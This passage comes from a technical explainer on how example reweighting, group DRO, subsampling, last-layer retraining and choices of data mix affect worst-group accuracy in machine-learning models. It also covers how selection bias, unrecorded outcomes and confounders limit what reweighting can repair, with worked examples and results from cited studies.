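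For these networks, the theorem assumes squared loss, a small learning rate, unlimited training time and example weights that settle at constants above zero. Real networks are narrower, usually have a different structure and are trained for a limited time. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that results for the nearly linear regime may not carry over to networks in general. The theorem is a good explanation of why weights tend to lose their effect, but they could still help in a particular case.

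### The boundary between two classes

Classifiers usually train with the logistic loss, which never reaches zero. Once every training example is on the correct side of the boundary, larger parameters make the model more confident and lower the loss, so the parameters keep growing.

In one dimension, suppose that the nearest example of class A is at −1 and the nearest example of class B is at 1. The model's score is s(x − c), where c is the position of the boundary and s is the slope. When s is large, the losses of the two examples are approximately e^(−s(1 + c)) and e^(−s(1 − c)). If B's example has w times the weight of A's, the weighted loss is lowest at

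c = −ln(w) / (2s).

A ninefold weight for B moves the boundary towards A by 0.22 when the slope is 5, by 0.05 when it is 20 and by 0.01 when it is 100. Even a 256-fold weight moves it by only 0.03 at a slope of 100. As the slope increases, the boundary approaches the midpoint for any weights. The midpoint is the maximum-margin boundary, which is as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides. Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent leads to the maximum-margin boundary for any linear classifier that can separate its training data. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) extended the analysis to weighted losses.

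Convergence can be very slow. In this example the gradient shrinks in proportion to e^(−s), where s is the slope, so it is about three million times smaller at a slope of 20 than at a slope of 5. So reweighting may still make a visible difference after a training run of ordinary length.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found the same pattern in real networks. They trained image classifiers on 5,000 photographs of cats and 5,000 of dogs, with relative class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the models classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, there was no clear relationship between the weights and that number. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed about a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting values. The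 first figure is based on majority votes over nine runs, which makes agreement more likely. Flipping 5% of the training labels made little difference, since the network could still fit all the examples.

The effect also faded when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to recognise paraphrases. Developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but with extreme weights its predictions took more than 100 to settle. This helps explain why weights appear to work in some studies but not in others.

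Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of the squared parameters to the loss, restored some of the effect of reweighting. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. The one-dimensional example suggests that this is because the L2 penalty stops the slope from growing, which keeps the boundary away from the midpoint, while dropout doesn't penalise large parameters. But the effect of a given weight then depends on the strength of the penalty. A ninefold weight moves the boundary by 0.22 if the penalty holds the slope at 5, but by only 0.05 if the slope is held at 20. Byrd and Lipton considered this a strange way to control the influence of a class, and asked how to choose the penalty.

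Zhai and colleagues discuss loss functions that avoid this difficulty by falling more slowly than the logistic loss as the model becomes more confident. With a loss of 1 divided by the margin (the score in favour of the correct class), a ninefold weight in the example puts the boundary at −0.5 whatever the slope, so the effect doesn't fade with further training. Another option is to require larger margins for small groups. Multiplying a group's scores by a factor changes the final boundary, while adding a constant to them affects only the course of training.

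### Stronger penalties and shorter training

In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues ran the experiments that provide the main evidence that regularisation makes group DRO work. They fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT on MultiNLI. They first trained until the models fitted the training data almost perfectly, then trained again with a much stronger L2 penalty, and then with the usual penalty for only a few epochs. The table gives the test accuracies.

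| Training | Dataset | ERM, average | Group DRO, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To convergence | Waterbirds | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| To convergence | CelebA | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| To convergence | MultiNLI | 82.5% | 82.0% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Strong penalty | CelebA | 95.8% | 93.5% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
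| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 94.6% | 91.8% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

At convergence, both ERM and group DRO classified at least 99% of the worst group's training examples correctly, so group DRO had almost no training error left to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues concluded that it did no better than ERM, which is fair for CelebA and MultiNLI but not for Waterbirds, where group DRO was 17 points better. The weights may still have had some effect there. ResNet-50 uses batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, and Byrd and Lipton found that weights still had some effect in such networks after 1,000 epochs. This can't be the whole explanation, because group DRO gave no gain on CelebA with the same network.

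Sagawa and colleagues strengthened the penalty by raising its coefficient from the usual 0.0001 to 1 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The models could then no longer fit every training example. ERM made its errors in the small groups, and its worst-group training accuracy fell to 35.7% on Waterbirds and 40.4% on CelebA. Group DRO kept worst-group training accuracy at 97.5% and 93.4%. The penalty also made training accuracy a better guide to test accuracy, so most of Group DRO's advantage carried over to new photographs. On MultiNLI, a stronger penalty gave similar or worse results.

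Early stopping works for a similar reason, since a model trained for only a few epochs hasn't had time to memorise the exceptions. It helped on MultiNLI, but group DRO with early stopping had an average accuracy 0.6 to 2.8 points lower than ERM stopped equally early.

Comparing models with the same penalty overstates group DRO's advantage, because the penalty severely damages ERM. On Waterbirds, the 63-point difference comes partly from ERM's fall from 60.0% to 21.3%. Group DRO's gains are still large when each method's best result in the table is used for each dataset, at 26 points on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI.

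A penalty too weak to reduce training performance probably won't improve worst-group performance. Zhai and colleagues proved for very wide networks with squared loss that if a penalised model's training loss is below ε, its predictions differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most a multiple of √ε. In their digit experiment, all three methods ended with the same parameters when the penalty coefficient was 0.1. A coefficient of 10 led to different parameters but prevented the training loss from reaching zero.

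### Why a larger model can be worse for the worst group

If reweighting fails because large models fit every training example, a smaller model might do better on the worst group. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* by weighting each group inversely to its size and varying the size of the model. On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 12.4% in training and 25.6% in testing. The largest networks had no training errors but a worst-group test error above 60%. On Waterbirds, worst-group test error was 26.6% for a small model and 42.4% for the best model without training errors. Average error fell as models grew. Without reweighting, worst-group error was high at every size.

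Their explanation is that training favours solutions that require little memorisation. In the earlier set of 1,000 bird photographs, 50 have the unusual background for their type of bird. Suppose the background is always clear, but the bird is easy to identify in only 90% of the photographs. A model that uses the background has to memorise the 50 exceptions, while a model that uses the bird has to memorise 100 unclear photographs. Training therefore favours the background, and multiplying the loss of the 50 exceptions by 19 doesn't change how many photographs each model has to memorise. A small model can't memorise either set, so the extra weight on the exceptions pushes it towards using the bird.

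The 2020 paper analyses this effect in a linear classifier with one genuine feature, one spurious feature and many noise features. Each example has different noise, so the model can memorise an example by putting large parameters on its noise. Maximising the margin is equivalent to separating the training data with the smallest possible parameters. The required sum of squared parameters grows with the number of minority examples if the model uses only the spurious feature, and with the size of the whole dataset if it uses only the genuine one. When the minority is small enough and the spurious feature is clear enough, maximising the margin therefore favours the spurious feature. In one such case, Sagawa and colleagues proved that the worst-group error is at least 2/3 with enough noise features, but below 1/4 for a reweighted model without any.

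Size alone isn't harmful, however. In simulations with 3,000 examples and a majority of 90%, a small model had the lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, while the error of very large models levelled off at about 55%. When the groups were equal in size, or when noise replaced the spurious feature, large models did better on the worst group too. These experiments varied the width of fairly simple models, so they provide little evidence about whether a larger pretrained network is worse than a smaller one.

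A shortcut can also be useful as long as the data stay the same. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off in ERM between a model's dependence on a spurious feature and its test loss on data like the training data. Developers who choose models by average performance therefore have a reason to keep the shortcut.

### Discarding data instead of reweighting it

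In the example with 1,000 photographs, suppose that a developer discards 900 of the 950 ordinary ones, which is called subsampling. A model that uses the background must now memorise 50 of the remaining 100 photographs, while one that uses the genuine feature, the bird, must memorise only about 10. Zhai and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to subsampling, because the discarded examples have a weight of zero and the model never has to fit them.

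In the 2020 experiments, subsampling all groups to the size of the smallest left only 3.4% of CelebA's training data. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The small reweighted network, which used all the data, had a worst-group error of 25.6% and an average error of 11.3%. With subsampling, larger models did better both on the worst group and on average. Byrd and Lipton had seen a related difference in their cat and dog classifiers, where removing images of one class clearly shifted predictions towards the other, but weights meant to correct the imbalance failed to do so.

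Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, give a geometric explanation. The maximum-margin boundary depends on the most extreme examples of each class, and a larger sample tends to contain more extreme ones. Suppose class A is normally distributed around −4 and class B around 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 10,000 examples of A is typically about −0.3, and the lowest of 100 examples of B is about 1.7. The boundary is halfway between them, at 0.7, which is too close to B and gives B an error rate of about 0.05%. With 100 examples of each class, the boundary is near 0 and B's error rate is about 0.003%.

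Reweighting can't correct this because it doesn't move the extreme examples. But subsampling has an advantage only if the distribution has tails. If both classes are spread uniformly over intervals of fixed length, even a moderate sample includes points near the ends, so discarding data makes no difference. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved similar results for imbalanced groups within balanced classes.

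Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared the methods on pretrained networks. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and dataset, and chose among them by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The last column shows the average with only a weak penalty and no early stopping.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Average, weak regularisation |
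|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% | 64.1% |
| Reweighted groups | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% | 66.4% |
| Subsampled groups | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% | 77.3% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% | 70.2% |

With careful tuning, reweighting and subsampling performed almost equally well. With weak regularisation, reweighting lost 12 points and was barely better than ERM, while subsampling lost only 1.5. Subsampling took a median of 5 minutes per epoch, against 33 for reweighting. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that early-stopped reweighting works partly because it resembles subsampling. Their reweighting drew examples from each group equally often, and they calculate that after three epochs on CelebA the model has seen only 44% of the majority examples.

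ERM's 79.7% on CelebA may be the most surprising number in the table, since it is nearly twice the 41.1% that Sagawa and colleagues reported in 2019. Neither version of ERM used group labels in training, but Idrissi and colleagues used them to choose the settings. This kind of tuning can account for much of the apparent benefit of a robust objective.

On MultiNLI, however, group DRO beat both forms of balancing by more than eight points. In the 2019 experiments, weighting groups inversely to their size had even done worse than ERM there. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that balancing is too drastic when few examples contain the misleading words, because it discards or neglects a lot of useful data to remove a mild correlation. Group DRO, by contrast, can stop adding weight to a group once its loss is no longer the highest. Subsampling by label alone makes the classes equally large but may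 discard most of a rare group. On CivilComments, it reduced worst-group accuracy to 51.2%, ten points below ERM.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network's last layer computes the output from a list of numbers that the earlier layers extract from the input. If an ERM model performs poorly on a group, the earlier layers may have failed to extract the relevant information, or the last layer may be using it badly. Kirichenko and colleagues introduced deep feature reweighting in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). The method is based on the assumption that the problem is in the last layer. It keeps the earlier layers of an ERM model and retrains the last one on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group.

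Suppose that the earlier layers extract two numbers from a bird photograph, each either −1 or 1. One correctly shows the background, which matches the type of bird in 95% of the training photographs. The other shows the type of bird and is right 90% of the time, whatever the background. A last layer fitted by least squares gives the background a coefficient of 0.67 and the bird 0.32, so it follows the background whenever the two numbers disagree. Its accuracy is 100% for the usual combinations of bird and background and 0% for the rare ones. When the layer is refitted on a balanced set, the coefficients become 0 and 0.8, and accuracy is 90% in every group, though average accuracy on data like the training data falls from 95% to 90%. The earlier layers already extracted the information needed, so retraining only had to change the two coefficients.

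Results on real photographs suggest that this is often roughly true. Luo and colleagues nearly doubled worst-group accuracy on CelebA by retraining the last layer. A network that misclassifies most blond men can therefore still contain most of the information needed to classify them correctly. Retraining the last layer also takes little compute, and it balances the groups through the choice of examples, so the effect doesn't fade during training as the effect of weights does.

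Retraining the last layer can't supply information that the earlier layers failed to extract. In the two-number example, if the number for the bird were right only 60% of the time, no last layer could be more than 60% accurate on both the rare and the usual combinations. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it can improve worst-group accuracy but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

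The features that the earlier layers extract depend partly on pretraining. In the linear example with three parameters, the starting point determined which solution training reached. Zhai and colleagues therefore consider pretraining on large datasets, or adding training examples, more promising than new weighting schemes, and recommend these approaches. However, pretraining does not guarantee high worst-group accuracy. Idrissi and colleagues used only pretrained ResNet-50 and BERT models, and those trained with ERM still had a worst-group accuracy of only 61.3% on CivilComments.

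*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) also corrects a finished model, but restricts the correction further. The method trains a model with ERM on 80% of the training data and runs it on the other 20%. It gives more weight to examples for which the model assigns a low probability to the correct label, and finds the few directions in which the internal representations of these examples vary most. It then learns an adjustment to the model's output that can use only those directions. This limits how much the adjustment can memorise, much as a strong penalty would.

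With no group labels for training or tuning, the method had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets. On intensive-care records, it was 6.1 points better than ERM's 72.1%. On a registry of heart patients, where ERM already reached 93.3%, the gain was only 0.9 points. Just Train Twice and a method that reweights the last layer both did substantially worse than ERM on the registry, so reweighting based on the model's mistakes can do harm even when only the last layer is retrained.

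Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested group DRO and deep feature reweighting with small training sets, extremely strong spurious correlations, and validation data that contained the same correlations. Methods that use explanations of a model's decisions generally did better than either. The most consistent of these methods generates altered versions of the training images to break the link between the shortcut and the label, so it changes the examples and not just their weights.

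The validation sets also contained too few minority examples for reliable tuning. This is a serious problem for reweighting and group DRO in particular, because both depend on a well-chosen penalty or stopping time.

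## How does biased data selection limit what reweighting can repair?

The training methods in the previous sections change how much each example counts, but not which examples are in the data. Selection bias is a difference between the data and the population caused by how the examples were collected or recorded. A dataset may contain too few members of a group, or none. Selection may depend on both the label and another attribute, which creates a correlation that doesn't exist in the population. Some people's outcomes may go unrecorded. Reweighting can fully repair some of these problems, but choosing the right weights often requires knowledge that the dataset doesn't contain.

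### Too few examples from a group

Suppose that a population is half A and half B, but a dataset of 1,000 people has 900 from A and 100 from B. Importance weighting corrects the proportions by multiplying the loss of each example z by

w(z) = P(z) / Q(z),

where P(z) is the example's probability in the population and Q(z) its probability in the training data. The weight is 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for A and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for B, a ratio of 1 to 9. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, prove that the expected weighted loss on the training data then equals the expected loss in the population. The reason is that Q(z) cancels:

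Σ Q(z) × [P(z)/Q(z)] × loss(z) = Σ P(z) × loss(z).

Reweighting can correct for biased selection only if every case that occurs in the population has some chance of entering the data. If P is the population distribution and Q is the distribution of the collected data, Q(z) must be above zero wherever P(z) is.

The weight is also inversely proportional to the probability that the example enters the data. If that probability depends only on the inputs, Cortes and colleagues show how to estimate it from a large unlabelled sample of the population. For example, if a fifth of the people of a certain type in that sample also appear in the labelled data, each of those labelled people gets a weight of 5. Vogel, Achab and colleagues (2020) note in *Weighted Empirical Risk Minimization* that the right weights are generally unknown but can often be derived from auxiliary information about the population,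 here the true shares of A and B. Group DRO doesn't need those shares.

Weighting has a statistical price. With weights of 1 and 9, the weighted average loss is the mean of the two group averages. If individual losses have variance σ² in both groups, the variance of that mean is

¼ × (σ²/900 + σ²/100) = σ²/360.

The 1,000 examples therefore have an effective sample size of 360, meaning they carry about as much information as 360 examples drawn directly from the population. The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, here 1,800² / 9,000 = 360. *FOSSIL* (2025) traces this formula to survey statistics. *balance* (2023), a paper on survey-weighting software, notes that the formula assumes the weights are unrelated to the outcome. The formula also describes only the overall average. The estimate of B's own loss still rests on 100 examples,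 whatever their weight.

Reweighting reduces the effective sample size more sharply as the underrepresented group gets scarcer. With 990 examples from A and 10 from B, the weights are 1 and 99, and the effective sample size is about 40. In an example from *Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias* (2017), the variance of the weights grows exponentially as the data cover a narrower part of the population.

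### No examples from a group

If B is missing altogether, Q(z) is zero for all its members and there is no loss to multiply. In the θ example, training on A alone gives θ = 0, and B has a loss of 1 under any weighting. CVaR and chi-squared DRO can't help either, since they only reweight the data. A developer needs examples of B from elsewhere or a reason to believe that what holds for A also holds for B.

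A dataset can also include only part of a group. If all the older patients in a dataset come from one hospital, giving them more weight increases that hospital's influence but adds no information about older patients elsewhere. Group labels based on age alone would not reveal this gap.

### Selection that creates a correlation

Suppose an illness is equally common among people who live near a hospital and people who live far from it. Ill people usually visit the hospital wherever they live, but healthy people come for check-ups mainly if they live nearby.

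| People | Population | Chance of entering the data | In the data | Correct weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, nearby | 1,000 | 80% | 800 | 1.25 |
| Ill, far away | 1,000 | 80% | 800 | 1.25 |
| Healthy, nearby | 1,000 | 80% | 800 | 1.25 |
| Healthy, far away | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 5 |

In the population, half of each group is ill. In the data, the share is still 50% for people who live nearby but 80% for those who live far away, so a model can learn that distance predicts illness. The weights in the last column remove this spurious correlation completely.

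Finding those weights is harder than in the case of A and B. An unlabelled population sample would show that each group has 2,000 people, while the data contain 1,600 from nearby and 1,000 from far away, which gives weights of 1.25 and 2. The weighted data then have the right number of people from far away, but 80% of them are still ill. Because selection depends on the label, correcting this requires knowing how often healthy people from far away enter the data, perhaps from a health survey of random residents. Giving all four combinations of illness and distance equal total weight would also work here, but only because the two are unrelated in the population; if they were related, equal weighting would remove that relationship from the data.

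### Outcomes that nobody recorded

Medical researchers often label untested patients as healthy. If doctors test one group less than another at the same level of risk, more of that group's cases are wrongly labeled healthy. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) calls this problem disparate censorship and gives the lower rate of colon cancer screening among Black patients as one example.

Suppose 200 of a group's 1,000 members are ill, but doctors find only 100 of them. The recorded rate is 10%, and giving the whole group more weight doesn't change it. Giving each recorded case a weight of 2.25 would raise the rate to 20%, but the other 100 ill people would still be recorded as healthy. Calculating that weight also requires knowing how many cases the doctors missed. The direction of the error matters too. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) points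 out that reweighting may partly correct under-recorded postpartum depression but increases missed cases in a group whose higher rate is real.

Leaving untested patients out of the data avoids these wrong labels, but it can make a model worse than useless for those patients. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) studies models that predict heart disease from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Only some forms of the disease are visible on an ECG. Doctors test most patients with an abnormal ECG, but they test patients with a normal one mainly when something else is worrying, such as symptoms or blood tests, which the model doesn't see. Tested patients with normal ECGs are therefore unusually likely to be ill.

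The next table applies the testing rates from Schubert and colleagues' simulation to a population in which 10% of patients have disease that does not show on an ECG. Among the other patients, 5% of those with a completely normal ECG and 35% of those with a highly abnormal ECG have visible disease.

| ECG | Risk among all patients | Risk among tested patients | Risk among untested patients |
|---|---|---|---|
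| Completely normal | 14.5% | 43.1% | 7.2% |
| Highly abnormal | 41.5% | 41.5% | 41.5% |

A model that learned perfectly from the tested patients would predict slightly higher risk for patients with a normal ECG than for those with an abnormal one, even though among untested patients, those with an abnormal ECG have almost six times the risk of those with a normal one.

Weights based on the ECG alone can't correct this, because they multiply every tested patient with a normal ECG by the same factor and leave the 43.1% unchanged. Weights based on both the ECG and the other warning signs that led doctors to test would work. In the simulation, doctors test 90% of patients with a normal ECG and other warning signs, but only 5% of those without any, so the weights would be about 1.1 and 20. The warning signs must have been recorded, though, and the few tested patients without warning signs would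 dominate the result.

Schubert and colleagues found a similar failure in real data. They fine-tuned three pretrained ECG models on patients who had undergone cardiac catheterisation, to predict which of them would need a blocked artery reopened or bypassed. The models' AUC was 0.740 to 0.770 among such patients, but 0.381 to 0.478, worse than guessing, among patients who had not been catheterised. The second test had to use a different outcome, major cardiac events within 30 days, because those patients have no diagnosis. The change of outcome could explain a weaker result, but it doesn't readily explain an AUC below 0.5. Among the uncatheterised patients, models trained on forms of the disease that are visible on an ECG still reached 0.680 to 0.709, while one trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG unchanged, had an AUC of 0.310.

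### How much data should each group have?

Even when weights can produce any mix of groups, the developer has to choose one. Equal shares are the usual target. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, asked what mix would be best if somebody could collect a dataset of fixed size from scratch. They model the risk of group g as

σ_g² / n_g^p + τ_g² / n^q + δ_g,

where n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n the number from all groups. The first term is error that only the group's own data can reduce, the second is error that anybody's data can reduce, and δ_g is what remains with unlimited data. The exponents p and q determine how quickly the error falls.

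Under this model, the average risk in the population is lowest when each group's share of the data is proportional to

(γ_g × σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)),

where γ_g is its share of the population. If σ is the same for all groups and p is 1, the best shares are proportional to the square roots of the population shares. For groups of 90% and 10%, the ratio is √0.9 to √0.1, or three to one, so the minority should supply 25% of the data. An extra example reduces error more in a group that has few, which partly makes up for the group's small weight in the average. Even a developer who cares only about average accuracy should therefore oversample the minority, though not up to half. If σ is zero for every group, the mix makes no difference.

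Rolf and colleagues varied the mix of two groups in each of five datasets while keeping the total size fixed. Average loss barely changed over a wide range of mixes, but on the two image datasets it rose sharply when one group was nearly absent. In a set of skin-lesion photographs, this happened when patients aged 55 or older made up less than 20% of the training data. The losses of the individual groups varied much more than the average did, so changing the mix could help one group with little increase in average loss.

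The fitted formulas also suggest that groups can respond very differently to added data. In the skin-lesion data, examples from older patients helped younger ones, but examples from younger patients did almost nothing for older ones. In the income data, the fitted exponent for women was 0.018, so doubling the number of women would reduce the first term by only about 1%. But Rolf and colleagues caution against reading much into such estimates, because quite different values can fit the same data.

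This uncertainty matters if developers use the formula for planning. In a simulated project to predict book ratings, Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews from each of two genres, then chose the mix that should minimise the larger of the two genres' losses. On average, this gave a lower worst-group loss than equal shares or population shares, with no increase in average loss. But across ten pilot samples, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost 0% to 4% for a new dataset of 5,000 reviews, and from almost 0% to 82% for one of 40,000.

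### When does a group's share matter?

In experiments by Alloula and colleagues, some groups did equally well without any fine-tuning data of their own, which suggests that the mix of groups is sometimes unimportant. The four datasets covered coloured handwritten digits, chest X-rays, skin lesions and online comments. For each attribute, such as sex or scanner type, they fitted a straight line to each group's accuracy across the 11 mixes. The average slope ranged from 0 to 0.14, so going from none of the data to all of it changed a group's accuracy by 0 to 14 percentage points on average.

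A group's starting accuracy correlated significantly with this sensitivity for X-rays and comments, but not for skin lesions. The group's share of the earlier training data did not correlate significantly with sensitivity on any of the three datasets.

Alloula and colleagues propose a different explanation, the latent separation hypothesis, that a group's share of the data matters to the extent that the model represents the group's members differently from other examples with the same label. They measure this difference by total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any one event under two distributions. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. In the digit data, where the task was to tell odd numbers from even, the distance between digits below 5 and the rest was 0.17, about twice the distance between red and green digits.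 Accuracy fell sharply for whichever range of digits was scarce in fine-tuning, but hardly changed when one colour was scarce.

They also prove a theorem about models that share the same earlier layers and differ only in the last one. If the distance between two groups is at most ε for each label, then switching from one last layer to another changes a group's accuracy by at most

2ε + the change in overall accuracy.

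With ε = 0.03 and an overall change of one point, no group's accuracy can change by more than seven points. With the digits' distance of 0.17, the limit is at least 34 points, which is too loose to be very informative. The theorem guarantees low sensitivity when separation is low, but it doesn't guarantee that more data will help when separation is high.

The bound also requires both groups to have the same share of positive labels. Suppose 90% of one group and 10% of an equally large one are ill, and the two groups' representations are identical for each label, so ε is 0. A model that labels everyone ill and one that labels everyone healthy both have an overall accuracy of 50%, but their accuracies on each group differ by 80 points. The bound does hold for balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on positive and negative cases, which Alloula and colleagues used in their experiments.

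The experiments support the hypothesis even outside the theorem's conditions. Separation and sensitivity were also correlated when all layers were trainable, with coefficients from 0.33 to 0.93. When Alloula and colleagues used a penalty to reduce separation by about 13%, the accuracy slope fell from 0.01 to 0.00. This is consistent with a causal role for separation, but the effect is very small. In two large radiology models, groups based on imaging procedure or X-ray angle were further apart than groups based on age, ethnicity or gender. Balancing the data by procedure or angle raised mean group accuracy by two or three points, while balancing by gender or race did little.

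A developer could therefore measure separation before paying for new data. The measurement is least reliable for small groups, where it tends to be too high. Coarse groupings can also mislead, since a model insensitive to the share of white patients may still be sensitive to the share of a particular minority. Alloula and colleagues warn that people could misuse such results to avoid investing in data for marginalised groups.

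### Many unbalanced mixes are almost as good

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, studied how to choose the mix of groups in training data, using a mathematical model with four groups, each defined by a label and one other attribute. Each example consists of two noisy, normally distributed signals, one for the label and one for the attribute. They could calculate the best linear classifier for the training data under any mix, and its adjusted accuracy, the unweighted average of the four group accuracies.

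The balanced mix had an adjusted accuracy of 0.921. No mix can beat it in this model, because the best classifier for balanced training data is by definition the one with the highest adjusted accuracy. But the best tenth of the 49³ = 117,649 mixes all scored at least 0.918, and some of those were far from balanced, so a developer may not need to find the last few hundred examples of a rare group. The calculation assumes unlimited data, and accuracy can still be low for one group when the average is high.

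To decide which data to add, Pan and colleagues first train an ordinary model and measure its accuracy on each of the four groups. They use these four accuracies to estimate how clearly the model can distinguish the label and the attribute. They then use the mathematical model to find which small change in the mix would raise adjusted accuracy fastest. They add data that shifts the mix that way, recalculate and repeat.

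They compared this with moving straight towards balance, using three starting mixes on each of four datasets. After 15 steps, their method's worst-group accuracy was higher in all 12 comparisons, by 1.4 to 12.2 points. These gains probably overstate the typical advantage, because they picked starting mixes for which their theory predicted a large difference. On an artificial version of Waterbirds, the method also beat an adaptation of Rolf and colleagues' approach, with 84.2% worst-group accuracy against 79.4%. The adaptation needed five training runs each time it estimated the direction, while the new method needed no extra runs.

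The same calculation can set the target for resampling old data. One Waterbirds mix had 28 images in its smallest group and 6,404 in its largest. Repeating images until all groups were equally large meant using each of the 28 about 229 times, and worst-group accuracy was 36.6%, slightly below the 37.6% without resampling. With the calculated target, each of the 28 appeared about 31 times and worst-group accuracy rose to 54.1%. (The paper's figures for discarding images to reach balance can't be right, since they put the worst group at 83.7% and the average of all groups at 77.7%.)

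### New data or new weights?

In the example with 900 people from A and 100 from B, reweighting gives an effective sample size of 360. Another 100 examples from B would raise it to about 655, while another 100 from A would raise it only to 364. The extra examples from B would also double the number used to calculate B's own loss, which no weighting can do.

Rolf and colleagues' experiments support the same conclusion. Importance weighting and group DRO helped most when a group made up very little of the data, and even then they helped less than a better mix of groups would have. Importance weighting had little effect on random forests, which combine many decision trees, and it made the book-rating model worse. On the two image datasets, group DRO reduced group losses more than importance weighting did.

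More data from the same source may not fix the problem, however. Doubling the records from the hospital in the earlier example would double the number of people from far away, but 80% of them would still be ill. Extra data can even hurt performance. In the skin-lesion collection, one study supplied 7,401 benign images and no malignant ones to a training set of 16,965. Leaving that study out raised the AUC from 0.890 to 0.905 on images from the other studies.

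New data repair selection bias only if they include the cases that the old process missed. For an absent group, this means finding its members. For unrecorded outcomes, it means testing some of the people whom doctors would not have tested, which may be unacceptable when the test is as invasive as catheterisation. Schubert and colleagues recommend choosing an outcome that the model's inputs can reveal, and evaluating the model on everyone it is meant for.

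Rolf and colleagues warn that targeting a group for data collection can expose its members to more surveillance or bypass their consent. They also warn that more examples won't help if annotators systematically mislabel the group's data.

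## What do confounders do to balanced and reweighted data?

Balancing can break a correlation between an attribute and the label, but how well the resulting model works depends on what caused the correlation. One possible cause is selection, as in the example of ill people who live far from a hospital. Another is a confounder, a variable that influences both the label and the attribute. Climate, for instance, influences which animals live in a place and whether there is snow on the ground. Photographs of polar bears therefore tend to show snow and photographs of cows tend to show grass, although neither the animal nor the ground cover causes the other.

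A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. For the photographs, it is

shape in the image ← animal ← climate → ground → background in the image.

The animal and the ground are correlated only because they share a cause, so the link between animal and background is spurious.

### Making the label and the attribute independent

Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, studied joint balancing, which gives an example with label Y and attribute Z the weight

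P(Y) × P(Z) / P(Y, Z).

The numerator is the frequency the combination would have if label and attribute were independent, and the denominator is its actual frequency. In one experiment, a network had to classify handwritten digits as low (below 5) or high. A strip of coloured noise at the top of the image was red for 95% of the low digits but only 10% of the high ones. For 500 low and 500 high digits, the weights are as follows.

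| Combination | Images | Number if independent | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, red | 475 | 262.5 | 0.55 |
| Low, blue | 25 | 237.5 | 9.5 |
| High, red | 50 | 262.5 | 5.25 |
| High, blue | 450 | 237.5 | 0.53 |

In the weighted data, 52.5% of the low digits and 52.5% of the high digits are red, so colour alone no longer predicts the label. The overall shares of each label and each colour stay the same. Discarding or repeating images to reach these proportions has the same aim.

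Balancing only the labels doesn't achieve this and can unbalance the attribute. Suppose half of 400 patients are women, including all 100 who are ill and 100 of the 300 who are healthy. Giving the ill and the healthy equal total weight raises women's share of the total weight from a half to two thirds, and every ill patient is still a woman.

### Four graphs with different results

Schrouff and colleagues applied joint balancing to four tasks with different causal graphs, using groups that each combine a label with an attribute. They then tested the models on data without the misleading links.

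| Task | Balancing | Accuracy on data like the training data | Accuracy without the links | Worst-group accuracy without the links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | None | 93.7% | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Digits | Joint | 87.1% | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Helpful reviews | Labels only | 65.8% | 55.8% | 9.2% |
| Helpful reviews | Joint | 57.4% | 58.3% | 39.9% |
| Digits with a second confounder | Joint | 76.9% | 64.7% | 55.5% |
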